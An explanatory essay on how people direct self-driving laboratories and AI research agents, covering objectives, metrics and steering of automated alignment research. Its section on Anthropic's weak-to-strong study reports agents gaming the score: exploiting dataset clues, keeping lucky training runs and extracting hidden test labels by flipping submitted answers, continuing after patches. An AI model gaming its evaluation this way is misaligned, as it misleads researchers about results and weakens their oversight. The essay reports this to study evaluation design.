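# Human skills for directing automated research on AI safety

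## Autonomous laboratories, AI research agents and the work left to people

In automated research, software chooses experiments, runs them and uses the results to decide what to try next. Chemists and materials scientists have worked this way for more than a decade, using robots to run the experiments. AI companies now do something similar with AI research agents, which are language models that use tools to propose, run and report experiments with little human help. Part of that work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. When agents do it, it is called automated alignment research.

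People who work with autonomous laboratories or AI research agents still set the goals, check the work and decide what to believe. Laboratory scientists have done this for longer and have written about it, so their experience is a reasonable place to look for the skills needed to direct AI agents. It is an imperfect guide, because much of the record comes from people who build these laboratories, and because a language model that edits code differs in important ways from a robot that mixes chemicals.

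### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses each next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that King helped to build. An earlier robot, Adam, started from rival hypotheses about yeast genes and selected experiments to distinguish between them. Eve was geared more towards searching a large space of chemical compounds efficiently, an approach the later self-driving laboratories adopted. King classes a robot that works through a fixed list of samples as ordinary automation, however fast it runs, because it doesn't use feedback from its results.

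People begin by setting the objective, which is the quantity the system must improve, and the range of experiments the machines may try. One run towards that objective is called a campaign, and it can take from tens to tens of thousands of experiments. Suppose researchers want the mixing ratio and baking temperature that give a thin film the highest conductivity. The software picks a recipe, pumps and a robot arm prepare the film, and an instrument measures its conductivity. The software then records the measurement, revises its predictions for the untried recipes, and picks again. The campaign ends when the budget runs out or the results stop improving.

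*Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, describes how machine learning is used in this loop to predict the properties of a candidate sample and to propose samples likely to have the properties the researchers want. Many laboratories predict properties with a surrogate model and choose among the candidates with an acquisition function.

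A surrogate model is a cheap statistical stand-in for the real experiment. Given a recipe, it returns a guess at the result and a measure of how unsure that guess is. The uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has already tested and large far away from them. An acquisition function turns the two numbers into a single score for how useful it would be to try that recipe next. A common version is

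score = predicted result + *k* × uncertainty,

where *k* is a number that people choose. Say the surrogate model predicts a conductivity of 80 for recipe A, give or take 2, and 74 for recipe B, give or take 10. With *k* at 0.5, A scores 81 and B scores 79, so the laboratory makes A and refines what already works. With *k* at 1, A scores 82 and B scores 84, and the laboratory tries the less familiar recipe instead.

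Researchers call this a closed loop when it runs without human intervention, though Canty and colleagues note that restocking and maintenance often aren't counted. The more important human contributions are also outside the loop. The cycle above doesn't test whether conductivity was the right quantity to improve, or whether the instrument measures it correctly.

### The same loop in software

An AI research agent working on alignment follows the same steps without a laboratory bench. It reads earlier results and proposes an experiment, such as a new way of training a model to admit its mistakes. It writes the code, trains the model and scores it on a test. Then it records its interpretation of the score and proposes another experiment. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a run of this kind, in which nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through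 a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI research agents differ from self-driving laboratories in two ways that matter for the people in charge. First, an agent usually has no separate surrogate model or acquisition function. The same language model makes the prediction and the choice, and it gives its reasons in prose, so a supervisor cannot simply look up how uncertain the system was about an option. Second, a self-driving laboratory, in King's definition, works within a defined experimental domain, while an agent that writes its own code can change almost anything its permissions allow, sometimes including the code that computes its score.

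Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sketch how people and agents might divide the work. The team belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. At an early stage, agents try to improve a model's scores on alignment tests, build new test environments and monitor other models' outputs for bad behaviour. People set the targets and research directions, and judge whether results will hold outside the experiment. At a later stage, agents also invent the metrics and research programmes, while people evaluate finished work, set the overall direction and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

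This is a conceptual sketch and not a survey of practice, but it contains the useful observation that, in the early stage, tasks that look mechanical involve many small decisions. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. A person who delegates this task also leaves the agent to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read the resulting transcript.

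### How much of the research agents now do

The companies' own figures from autumn 2026 cover all AI research, including alignment. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", the company's term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. The company says its staff still set research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, halt or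 release a system.

They also step in often, and did so at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

According to a second OpenAI report, published on 18 November, agents in October finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

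OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

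Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research its model Claude performs. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, grouped them, and had Claude rate each group on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The reliance on Claude's ratings is the method's weak point. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

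According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of them go to a person.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

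### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

OpenAI's September success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the company could establish, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Much alignment research fits neither description. Bowkis and colleagues use a distinction that helps explain why.

A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether the result is right. Writing the code that runs an honesty test on a model is crisp, because the code either meets its specification or doesn't. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer. One example is deciding from a transcript whether a model tried to deceive its user or made a mistake. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people recognise a good answer even when they cannot define one.

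A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task whose results people systematically misjudge. An example from alignment is predicting, from tests on today's models, how a more capable model will behave once it can cause serious harm. Researchers cannot safely release the model to find out, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as scores on honesty tests. They then have to judge how far to trust those proxies. Adding reviewers helps little if they all share the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also include steering a whole body of research and combining evidence whose errors may be related. They argue that undetected mistakes in these tasks could make a dangerous model look safe.

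This problem affects research on making models more capable less. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training, and the benchmark measures roughly what they want. A self-driving laboratory works the same way when its objective is conductivity. Evidence from these laboratories should therefore apply best to the parts of alignment research where success can be measured clearly, and its value for the rest is an open question.

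### What laboratory researchers wanted to keep

Materials scientists have already had to consider which parts of their work to automate. Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, surveyed 102 of them for Toyota Research Institute. The survey ran from 23 March to 2 April 2023, according to the paper's supplement. Sixty-five respondents did at least some experimental work, and 37 worked mainly in computation or theory. The team recruited them through collaborators, social media and Slack groups, and acknowledges that they may have known more about automation than materials scientists in general.

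Efficiency was by far the leading reason to automate, and researchers' happiness and safety came last. Researchers with the most experience of automation cared more about gaining new capabilities. When 55 experimentalists named the slowest step in their work, such as making battery cells or setting up instruments, 64% wanted it automated.

Automating the full scientific workflow was much less popular. Of the 54 experimentalists who answered the question, 26% were comfortable with it. The others wanted to keep some tasks for people, including generating hypotheses, defining objectives, designing experiments, interpreting data and adjusting a delicate experiment as it ran.

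Some of the respondents' reasons for preferring partial automation were practical. Preparing a material can be easy for a person and hard for a robot, and speeding up one step saves little time if another step is the bottleneck. Other reasons concerned understanding. One respondent pointed out that a researcher who processes data step by step can notice irregularities that don't appear in the finished dataset. Some respondents also wanted to keep doing part of the work because they enjoyed it.

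Respondents worried that an automated system would draw wrong conclusions or fail to act on something new, and Hung and colleagues add that optimisation alone does not always lead to discovery. They suggest that many students may find looking after robots as dull as bench chemistry, or duller. Unlike the other respondents, self-described experts in automation had no concerns about trusting it, though only 13 experts answered the question about negative feelings. Experience may remove unfounded worries, or people who distrust automation may not become experts in it.

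These opinions come from a small group and predate today's research agents. The survey also defined "automation" as robots and hardware, so anyone who mentioned hypotheses or interpretation went beyond the definition. The practical objections mostly no longer apply when the whole experiment is software, but the worry about understanding still does, because a researcher who reads only an agent's summary never handles the data.

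Preferences have since shifted, at least among willing users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when working on a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

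Hung and colleagues turned the range of preferences into six levels of laboratory autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Each row below gives the minimum automation for a level.

| Level | Carrying out experiments | Data analysis | Data interpretation | Decisions | Communication between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Minimal | Minimal | None | None | None |
| L1 | Some convenient steps | Partial | None | None | None |
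| L2 | Some critical steps | Full | Convenient data only | Machine assists | Partial |
| L3 | Most steps | Full | Critical data | Machine leads, with human input as needed | Full, one workflow |
| L4 | All but occasional sample transfers | Full | Full, with simple models | Machine decides, human supervises | Full, several workflows |
| L5 | Full | Full | Full, and experts trust it | Machine decides, no human in the loop | Full, coordinated workflows |

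A laboratory's overall level is that of its least automated area of work. In one project on charging and discharging batteries, software handled all the analysis, interpretation and decisions about what to test. Hung and colleagues still rated it L2, because people had to load the cells, start and stop the cycling and decide when the experiment was over. In 2024 they placed most discovery laboratories between L0 and L2, with a few entering L3.

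The pattern tends to reverse for an AI research agent. Running the experiment and passing data between steps are comparatively easy in software, and interpretation and decisions limit the agent's level. The L5 entry for interpretation requires that experts trust the system's reading of the data. That is less reassuring in alignment than in materials science, because experts can trust a wrong reading when a task is hard to supervise.

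### Six skills

The work left to people requires several skills, and someone can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose a team asks agents to find a training method that makes a model more honest.

Setting the objective means deciding, before the campaign starts, which metric the agents should try to raise, such as the share of its own errors that a model admits. Steering begins once results arrive, and covers redirecting the agents, narrowing their search or stopping them. Research judgement, often called research taste, is the ability to tell which questions and proposals are worth pursuing, and without it a person can steer a project efficiently to a result that nobody needs.

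Research judgement applies mostly to work that nobody has done yet. Catching errors means discovering that a finished result is wrong, for instance because the agent's code counted refusals as honest answers. Error-catching was the skill at issue when outside chemists disputed the new materials reported by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Calibrating trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. It determines which results get a thorough check, so even a careful reviewer will miss an error if they trust the wrong results and spend their time checking others.

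Trust calibration deals with individual results. Weighing a body of evidence means combining many results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a model is to be safe to deploy. How the studies relate to each other matters as much as the quality of each one. If ten studies all find the model honest but used the same flawed test, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would.

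## Setting the objective and the measure of success

An automated system needs a goal it can measure, but researchers usually start with a broader aim, such as a longer-lasting battery or a more honest model. To turn that aim into a quantity that software can raise or lower, someone has to choose a question, a measurement and a score. A team can get one of these wrong even if the other two are right.

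The team that wants a training method to make a model more honest might ask whether a model that learns to admit mistakes in its code also admits mistakes elsewhere. To measure this, the team might give the model tasks it usually fails, ask it how they went, and have a second model classify the answers. The score might be the share of failures that the model admits. The question and the measurement are reasonable, but the score is flawed because a model that reports failure every time, even when it succeeded, would get a perfect score.

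### From a distant aim to a usable reward

The aims that motivate research are usually too remote to guide an experiment. *The future of self-driving laboratories* (Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of climate change. That aim breaks down into better solar power, wind power and energy storage, and then into cheap, stable battery chemistries, but none of these goals can serve as the reward for a campaign. The laboratory can measure how a battery performs over a brief test, for example, and a person has to judge whether that result has much to do with the aim.

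Hysmith and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way that doesn't serve the purpose behind it. They suggest mapping the links between experimental results and distant aims by mining the literature, studying which past findings proved economically useful, and polling experts. They think language models could help, because they gave plausible answers to questions such as what to study under a microscope to understand plasticity. They did not test these proposals.

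Needing a numerical measure of success can also distort which questions get studied. An opinion piece in Chemistry World argues that closed-loop laboratories favour chemistry that is easy to automate. Its author promotes training in statistical experiment design, so has some interest in keeping scientists involved. But *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the McNamara fallacy, the habit of attending to what is easy to count and neglecting the rest, influences which problems AI agents work on. In alignment, the equivalent would be to study only the failures that already have a public benchmark.

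### Four attempts at a measurement

Even with a clear question, finding a measurement that a machine can carry out may take most of the effort. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The team was working on flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. The molecules that carry the charge, called redoxmers, must survive for a long time while charged, and the team wanted to know which solvents keep them stable. This was difficult to measure from the start because the better the solvent, the longer it takes to see any decay.

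The team's usual method was electron paramagnetic resonance (EPR), which detects the unpaired electrons in a charged redoxmer. The signal fades as the molecules decay, and the rate of fading gives their half-life. The results were trustworthy, partly because special glassware kept air out for the one to four weeks a test could last. But a person had to fill each narrow tube by hand inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, and the instrument took one sample at a time. An earlier study of just 15 combinations had required four months of instrument time.

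The team next tried nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), using a benchtop instrument whose robot could handle 120 tubes. NMR could not usefully detect the charged molecules, so the team tracked their decay products instead. Ordinary caps let in air, and chemists' usual airtight tubes did not suit the robot's gripper, so the researchers improvised a seal from silicone rubber and paraffin wax that they had to apply by hand. The larger problem was that the spectra contained overlapping peaks, some of which moved as the chemistry changed, and machine-learning software could not reliably track them. Each reading also took three to five minutes, which made it hard to follow more than ten samples at once.

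Gas chromatography, the third method, separates a mixture so that each product gives its own peak, which is much easier for software to read. But battery salts clog the instrument, so the team had to change how it charged the redoxmer. The sampling needle also pierced the vials' seals and let in air, and a nitrogen-filled canopy only slowed the leak. The team worked around the leak by preparing fresh vials in batches, with 500 injections over 50 days, but this was expensive and wasteful, and every sample still took 15 minutes.

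Robertson and colleagues note that chemists would accept all three methods in other settings. The team finally succeeded with a cruder method based on colour. Charged redoxmer solutions are strongly coloured and fade as the molecules decay, so the team borrowed a plate reader from biomedical research, which measures the colour of up to 384 tiny wells on one plate. Two readers could handle 768 samples a week.

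Measuring fading let the team test many samples in parallel, a trade it called "bartering information content." Fading shows how fast a redoxmer decays but not what it turns into, which NMR and chromatography had helped to reveal. That loss is acceptable if the goal is to find the most stable solvents, but serious if the goal is to explain why the others fail.

The plates then caused trouble of their own, and the researchers found most of it by looking at them:

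- **Air leaks.** In the first tests, outside a glovebox, the control wells lost their colour from the top down. The team concluded that air was passing through the sealing film, and moved the work into a glovebox.
- **Dissolving plates.** Manufacturers make most plates for water-based biology, often from polystyrene. When the researchers tried battery solvents by hand, one well turned black almost immediately. Over ten days others followed, including one holding ethyl methyl carbonate, among the most common battery solvents. A second plastic did better but also clouded or dissolved with some solvents, and the final experiments used expensive glass-coated plates.
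- **Condensation.** After two hours, dew formed on the seal and shifted the measured spectra. Shaking the plates and changing the shape of the wells reduced the problem, and new data-processing software corrected much of what was left.

Any of these faults could have corrupted the score without stopping the campaign. Software that ranks solvents by how slowly the colour fades cannot distinguish a reactive solvent from a leaky well. If a well containing a good solvent had leaked, the software would have avoided that solvent and been unlikely to test it again.

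Robertson and colleagues estimate that machine learning found good solvents only two to three times faster than a well-designed random trial. Switching from EPR to plate readers took them from 15 combinations in four months to hundreds of samples a week. A sample isn't quite the same unit as a combination, but the change of measurement clearly sped up the work more than the choice of algorithm did. This is one team's retrospective account, with no comparison laboratory, but its frankness about what went wrong makes it more believable than most descriptions of these systems.

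Catalysis researchers Scheurer and Reuter take a similar view in a perspective for *Nature Catalysis*. They argue that testing a material is usually the slowest step in their field, because researchers have to watch it degrade over a long period. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025), they expect larger gains from new tests designed for self-driving laboratories than from automating existing ones.

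### Turning several goals into one score

The Argonne team mostly cared about one property. In many projects, several properties matter, and an optimiser that compares candidates by a single number needs a rule for combining their scores. The obvious rule is the arithmetic mean. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies *k* scores together and takes the *k*th root.

Suppose agents propose several training methods, and the team scores each resulting model from 0 to 1 for honesty and for helpfulness.

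| Resulting model | Honesty | Helpfulness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but useless | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Moderate at both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Honest and barely useful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

In the top two rows, the arithmetic mean is higher for the useless model than for the moderate one, because a high score on one goal makes up for complete failure on the other. Agents optimizing it can put all their effort into whichever score is easiest to raise. The geometric mean is zero for the useless model and higher for the moderate one, so agents optimizing it have to make some progress on every goal.

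Changing the weights in the arithmetic mean can't make the moderate model win if there is a fourth model that scores 0 for honesty and 0.9 for helpfulness. Whatever weights the team chooses, as long as they add up to 1, one of the two extreme models will score at least 0.45 and beat the moderate model's 0.4. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that, for some shapes of trade-off, a weighted sum cannot select the compromises in the middle. The paper recommends choosing the formula together with the kind of decision it is meant to represent.

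Even under the geometric mean, a helpfulness of only 0.2 is enough for the lopsided model to beat the moderate one in the table's last row. If the team would never release a model that unhelpful, it needs a separate pass-or-fail rule or a higher zero point.

*Multiple responses*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes a common industrial method in which engineers set a range for each property. A result outside the acceptable limits scores 0, a result on target scores 1, and the overall score is the geometric mean. A zero on any property makes the overall score zero, so where to put the zero is one of the most important choices. In one example, a rubber for tyre treads has to resist abrasion, be stiff enough, and have the right stretch and hardness. The best recipe scores 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76 on these, for an overall 0.596. Stiffness earns nothing extra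 once it reaches its target, which removes the incentive to keep raising it at the expense of the other properties. But people chose the limits, and different limits could have given a different recipe the top score.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* used a geometric mean to score alignment agents across safety benchmarks. Zero on each benchmark was the untrained model's result, so a method that showed no improvement on just one benchmark scored zero overall.

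### Claude agents and weak-to-strong training

Anthropic's nine-agent run, published in April 2026, is a good test of objective-setting in alignment because the researchers described both the metric and the ways the agents exploited it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can study this now by having a small model stand in for the person and label training data, with many mistakes. A stronger model then learns from those labels, and the aim is to train it to do much better than the small model.

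Wen and colleagues scored each attempt by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels reaches 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 75%, the gap recovered is 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the student trained on the teacher's labels is no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as the student trained on correct labels.

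The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, checked how well each weak label fitted the stronger model's internal representations of similar examples, then trained on the half of the data that fitted best. Wen and colleagues describe some of the ideas as alien, though they could still understand them all.

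The scores of 0.23 and 0.97 aren't directly comparable, because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they wanted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into something closer to a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from fitting that particular test set.

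Results on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had found. The researchers tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code, apparently because it relied on the stronger model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there than in mathematics. A third trial, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements poorly, and they had not yet tried richer ways of doing it.

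### How the agents gamed the metric

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and none of the researchers had predicted them.

Some agents exploited patterns in the data. In the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. The coding task contained solutions written by several language models, and an agent learned to group them by model, then worked out which groups tended to be right. In other cases, agents wrote tests for the code and ran them. This is a sensible way to check code, but it is irrelevant to the research question because it uses neither the weak teacher nor the stronger student.

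Other tricks exploited the scoring. Because training involves some randomness, an agent could train many copies of a model and keep the luckiest. In an extreme case, an agent used that copy to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server. An agent could submit its predictions, flip one of them and submit again. Each test item had only two possible answers, so the change in score revealed the correct one. The agents used this method to recover the labels of the five items they were least sure of.

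When Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and kept using tricks. In mathematics and coding, a second test set with harder or different problems did not expose the shortcuts, because it contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to game, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

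These failures came from different choices. Predicting labels from a solution's author worked because of a flaw in the measurement, since the data still contained a clue that the researchers had tried to remove. Flipping answers worked because the score revealed too much about individual items. Better server security would have stopped the flipping but would not have removed the clue from the data.

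### What the people had to specify

Wen and colleagues delegated the ideas, the experiments and the analysis, but they still made many decisions themselves. They chose a question that stands in for supervising very capable AI, and two models with a large enough gap between them. The weaker model had to do better than chance, and both had to be small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. They picked the datasets, split them for training and testing, and balanced correct and incorrect coding answers at each level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not reveal whether an answer was correct. They also tuned the comparison methods and decided what the server would report.

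The choice of small models resembles Argonne's choice of plate readers. It allowed far more experiments but gave less information about the large models that developers release. It also influenced which ideas could score well. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent trying to raise its score would have had good reason to abandon these methods.

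People had less to gain from specifying how the agents worked. In informal development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, and very specific research ideas, which Claude had generated in advance, led to worse results than vague directions. These findings are only suggestive. But giving each of the nine agents a different broad direction did help. The team improved faster and reached a higher score than when all nine started without one, because the undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches.

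Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. This is persuasive for problems like the one they studied, where researchers have the correct labels and can calculate a score. They chose the problem partly because it can be scored, and they say that most alignment research cannot be graded this way. In the real version of the problem, with a more capable system, there may be no one who has the correct labels, and researchers could not then calculate the score.

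### Agents that write their own objectives

Many researchers say that people should keep control of the objective. Hysmith and colleagues write that reward functions must originate in human goals. Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that people should frame objectives, set constraints, govern risks and interpret results, and compared this to choosing the destination of a self-driving car. The Fritz Haber Institute, summarizing Scheurer and Reuter, wrote instead about what AI is able to do. It said that AI could find the best experiments within a given framework but could not yet question the framework or redefine the scientific question. These are all opinions, which can now be compared with experiments.

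*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system built to automate this part of the work. In its outer loop, agents analyze the latest results, propose new objectives and write the code that scores them. An inner loop then searches for candidates that score well on those objectives. Scientists can help with both the analysis and the planning, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

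In one project, the team asked SAGA to design new antibiotics, with high potency, low toxicity and a structure unlike existing drugs as the initial objectives. When these objectives were fixed, the search over-optimised predicted potency and proposed molecules that made poor drugs. When SAGA could revise them, its agents found that potency and drug-likeness conflicted, and that many top candidates contained chemical groups the body breaks down quickly. They added a score for metabolic stability, which experts later judged to be correct. The researchers made 28 of the resulting molecules. Four strongly inhibited *E. coli* when combined with a compound that weakens the bacterium's outer membrane, and one of these also showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose.

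In a second project, the team designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to bind a protein involved in cancer. They tested 24 candidates, and three worked. None of the standard computer metrics separated those three from the rest with statistical significance, but a composite score built by SAGA did (*p* = 0.03). With only three successes, this is weak evidence that the score would be useful elsewhere, but it does show that an agent can produce a useful proxy where the standard ones are poor.

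In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on real laboratory equipment. An operator asked it to improve the yield of a chemical reaction and favour greener conditions, without defining "greener". The agent wrote a score that penalised heavy use of catalyst, reagents and light. This score closely matched those that the laboratory's operators had designed by hand for other projects.

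Later the operator dropped the green goal, and the agent reused its data to search for yield alone. Yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, while the green score fell from 82.5 to 74.4. A campaign directed by people on the same equipment had reached a yield of 70.9%, but it used 50 experiments, compared with the agent's 23, and more than twice as much starting material. Which campaign did better depends on how much yield is worth relative to material, which cannot be determined from the experiments.

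The same agent also made a scoring mistake. Möller and colleagues asked it for a liquid mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The program that the agent's software wrote recorded every failed test as 180°, an extremely bad result. One test failed because the recipe needed more ethanol than the equipment could supply, and the optimiser kept ethanol levels low for the next eight experiments. Two more failed because a light had shifted and the camera could not find the droplet's edge. Those two recipes came from a promising range, but the false 180° readings made that range look bad. An experimentalist traced the fault to the light. When the agent reviewed the data, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing and proposed a corrected campaign, which the operator approved.

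It then reached 67.8°, concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with those two ingredients, and recommended changing them. In a separate computer search for porous materials, the agent found that most of the combinations it was considering could not be built, and redefined the search. Agents can now revise a score, a search space and even the assumption that a target is achievable, so the claim that AI cannot question its framework, which was reasonable in January 2025, is no longer true in general. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), one agent writes proxy objectives while another advises it on what the next objective should emphasise.

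In SAGA's trials, scientists still supplied the main goals and the metrics for judging the results, and it was Möller's operator who wanted greener chemistry and then changed course. Agents didn't choose the overall aim in these studies, so the studies cannot show that agents would do it badly. The better argument for leaving the choice to people is that it depends on what they value. The *Chemistry World* piece makes this point about trade-offs between goals, which are often business decisions involving several groups with different priorities. A more capable agent could describe the options better, but someone would still have to tell it whose priorities count.

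In alignment, a metric that agents invent can be hard to check. When SAGA's agents invented a score for antibiotics, the researchers could make the molecules and see whether they killed bacteria. Researchers can often check a score for honesty only against another proxy, which may have the same flaw. Wen's agents exploited a metric that people had spent considerable effort protecting, and agents that also write the metric could build in a shortcut without anyone intending it. A team that lets agents write the metric should at least keep back a test that the agents did not design and cannot query.

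## Steering automated research while it runs

Steering means watching an automated run and changing its settings without approving each step. It starts once someone has set the objective and ends when the run does, before anyone checks the finished result. Suppose a team has agents searching for a way to train a more honest model, and on the second day it notices that they are all refining the same method. The team can tell half of them to try something else while the others continue.

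Steering can include changing the metric, so it overlaps with setting the objective. But someone who changes the metric during a run has already seen how the system responded to the first one, which the person who chose it had to guess in advance.

Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, point out that most published campaigns involved little steering. People set up the software, restocked the materials and let the system run until it had used up its experiments. That is reasonable for a run of a few days, but less so for one that lasts months. Snapp and Brown drew on a two-year campaign they had just finished to write a guide for operators, who rarely receive training.

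### A campaign of 25,000 experiments

The team searched for shapes that absorb a lot of energy when crushed, as packaging and car crumple zones do. They used the Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher (BEAR), a system at Boston University with five 3D printers, a robot arm, a scale and a machine that crushes each part and records the force.

The measure of success was energy-absorbing efficiency. Padding that pushes back too hard will damage whatever it protects, so the calculation includes a limit on the stress. Efficiency is the energy a part absorbs before the stress exceeds that limit, divided by the most it could absorb if the stress stayed exactly at the limit until the part was flat.

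*Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2023) reports 25,387 experiments on seven polymers, typically run at 50 a day. Just over half, 13,250, gave valid data. The best part reached 75.2%, compared with the previous record of 71.8% for balsa wood. Further tests of the same design averaged 73.1%, still better than balsa.

People chose only 730 of the valid experiments by hand, some of them to confirm earlier results. They contributed mainly by changing how the software chose experiments, and they used 23 different selection rules over the campaign. Snapp and colleagues say that large jumps in performance usually came from either a lucky choice by the software or a change made by people, and they give three examples of jumps that came from people's changes.

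At first, the software tried to raise efficiency at one fixed stress limit. A part could score badly for several reasons, and the score did not distinguish between them. From experiment 4,829 on, the team recorded each part's best efficiency at any stress limit and the limit at which it occurred. The best result soon rose from 45% to 55%.

At experiment 15,678, the researchers noticed that many parts made from rigid plastics had the right mass but the wrong height. They had been heating the printer bed after each print to make the part easier for the robot to remove, and the force of removal was bending the plastic. They began letting these parts cool before removal, and the best result rose from 60% to 68%.

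At experiment 17,730, they saw that the software's predictions were consistently too low for the best parts. They had it choose experiments using a model trained only on results close to the best one so far. Efficiency then rose from 70.6% to the final 75.2%.

The team had no second laboratory running without these changes, so it's hard to say how much of each gain came from the change and how much from further searching. The heated bed is the most convincing case because the researchers found a physical cause. The fault was also more damaging than it looked, because the system discarded any part whose height was more than 5% off target. It had been throwing away results from rigid plastics, the materials used in every design that eventually passed 70%.

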